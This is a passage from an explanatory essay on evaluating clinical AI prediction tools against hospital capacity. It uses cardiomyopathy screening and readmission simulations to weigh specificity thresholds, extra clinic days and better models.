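A hospital can work out these limits before it buys or builds anything. *Designing Clinically Useful AI* (Parsa, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) proposes that health systems write a target product profile for each use of AI. Developers of drugs and diagnostic tests already use such profiles, which set out the minimum and ideal performance of a product that doesn't exist yet. For a prediction model, the profile would depend on the steps that follow an alert, the number of patients each step can handle, and the value of each outcome.

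Parsa and colleagues use the example of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle that doctors often miss. AI tools can detect it from an electrocardiogram with AUCs above 0.95. Patients flagged by the tool then need a triage appointment and, if the suspicion remains, a place in a specialist clinic. The researchers simulated this pathway with the weekly appointment numbers at Stanford Health Care. They assumed that up to 5% of untreated patients die of the disease each year, compared with 0.5% of treated patients, and tried many combinations of sensitivity and specificity.

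At current capacity, the tool reduced deaths compared with ordinary referral by primary care doctors only if its specificity was about 92.5% or higher. Below that, false positives overwhelmed the clinics. With 50% more appointments, a specificity of 85% could be enough, even though it doubles the false positives from 75 to 150 for every 1,000 people without the disease. If 2 in 1,000 of the people screened had the disease and the tool caught 90% of them, there would be about 42 false positives for each true positive at 92.5% specificity and 83 at 85%.

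In the simulation, triage removes all the false positives, so they do no direct harm. *H* is therefore zero, as in the sepsis simulation, and the required specificity of 92.5% comes entirely from the price of an appointment. A hospital that also counted the worry and lost time of a false positive would need an even higher specificity.

The profile also shows when no threshold can help. Parsa and colleagues found thresholds that reduced deaths at current capacity for an example model with an AUC of 0.95, but none for another with an AUC of 0.85. The hospital could still add a second test before triage, such as an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), because the required specificity applies to the whole series of tests and not to the AI tool alone.

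### Is capacity really fixed?

A critic could object that this approach treats the shortage as fixed, when the ward has time for only 45 work-ups because of decisions about hiring and budgets. At a 20% threshold, the 11 cases that a 10% threshold would have caught count as the model's false negatives, and nothing on the hospital's dashboard links them to staffing. The ward also looks adequately staffed, because its doctors have time to respond to every alert.

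Hospitals can misuse the formula in the way the objection describes, but they also need *L* to question their staffing, because *L* is the value of one more place. Suppose *L* is one ninth of *B*. If acting on a case gains half a year of healthy life, worth $50,000, *L* is about $5,600. That is far more than the $300 in staff time that a work-up costs, so the hospital should pay for more work-ups. If acting on a case gains only 0.01 of a year, worth $1,000, *L* is about $110, which is less than the cost of a work-up, so the hospital shouldn't expand.

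*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) estimated the value of extra staff time using data from 19,331 surgical admissions to a Los Angeles hospital, 5.0% of which led to an emergency readmission within 30 days. The simulation assumes that a clinician sees the eight patients with the highest predicted risk each working day, and that a visit prevents a tenth of the readmissions that would otherwise follow. The paper compares a model that uses laboratory results (AUC 0.85) with one that doesn't (AUC 0.73).

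| Clinic days per week | Readmitted patients seen, without laboratory results | Readmitted patients seen, with laboratory results | Net savings, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 155 | 258 | $301,990 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 263 | 423 | $469,070 |
| Monday to Friday | 502 | 672 | $523,850 |

The better model's advantage fell from 66% with one clinic day to 34% with five, because a clinician who sees more patients reaches many of the right ones even with a weaker model. Extra days also had diminishing returns, as extra slots did in Jung and colleagues' simulation of care planning. With the better model, 30% of the patients seen on Mondays were later readmitted, compared with about 20% of the patients added by Wednesdays and 10% of those added by the other three days. Adding Wednesdays raised net savings by about $167,000 over the 847 simulated days, and adding the other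 three days raised them by about $55,000 more.

If the hospital has one clinic day and the weaker model, buying the better model would raise the number of readmitted patients seen from 155 to 258, and adding a clinic day on Wednesdays would raise it to 263. These gains are almost equal, and the extra day would cost about $73,000 in clinician time, so buying the model is the better choice if it costs less than that to install and run.

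When places are scarce, theoretical work tends to favour adding more of them over improving prediction. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) finds that if resources are very limited and a model explains even a small part of the variation in outcomes, expanding access improves welfare far more than improving prediction. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for small screening programmes, and suggests that expanding capacity is probably worthwhile at least until there are as many places as people in need. Better prediction matters more when the existing model is poor.

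These results compare improvements of equal size, but a hospital has to compare what the same amount of money would buy. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* treats the costs of both options as known and leaves that comparison to the people who run the programme. A software upgrade may cost less than one nurse, while twenty intensive care beds cost more than almost any model.

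The value of a place also depends on what the hospital is trying to achieve. *Managing admission and discharge processes in intensive care units* varies the number of beds in a simulated unit. When the admission and discharge rules were designed to save lives, cutting the unit from 35 beds to 30 caused about 7 more deaths on average and cost the hospital about €1.3 million. When the rules were designed to protect profits, the same cut caused more than 11 more deaths and cost about €0.6 million.

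It is right to treat the number of doctors as fixed when deciding which 45 patients to see tonight, but not when setting next year's budget, because the hospital could hire more. The hospital can keep these decisions separate by recording the 10% threshold it would use with enough doctors, the 20% threshold it uses now, and the difference in results. On the invented ward, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% would find 11 more cases per 1,000 patients and require 65 more work-ups. If managers see those figures and decide that the extra doctors cost too much, they will have made that decision openly.
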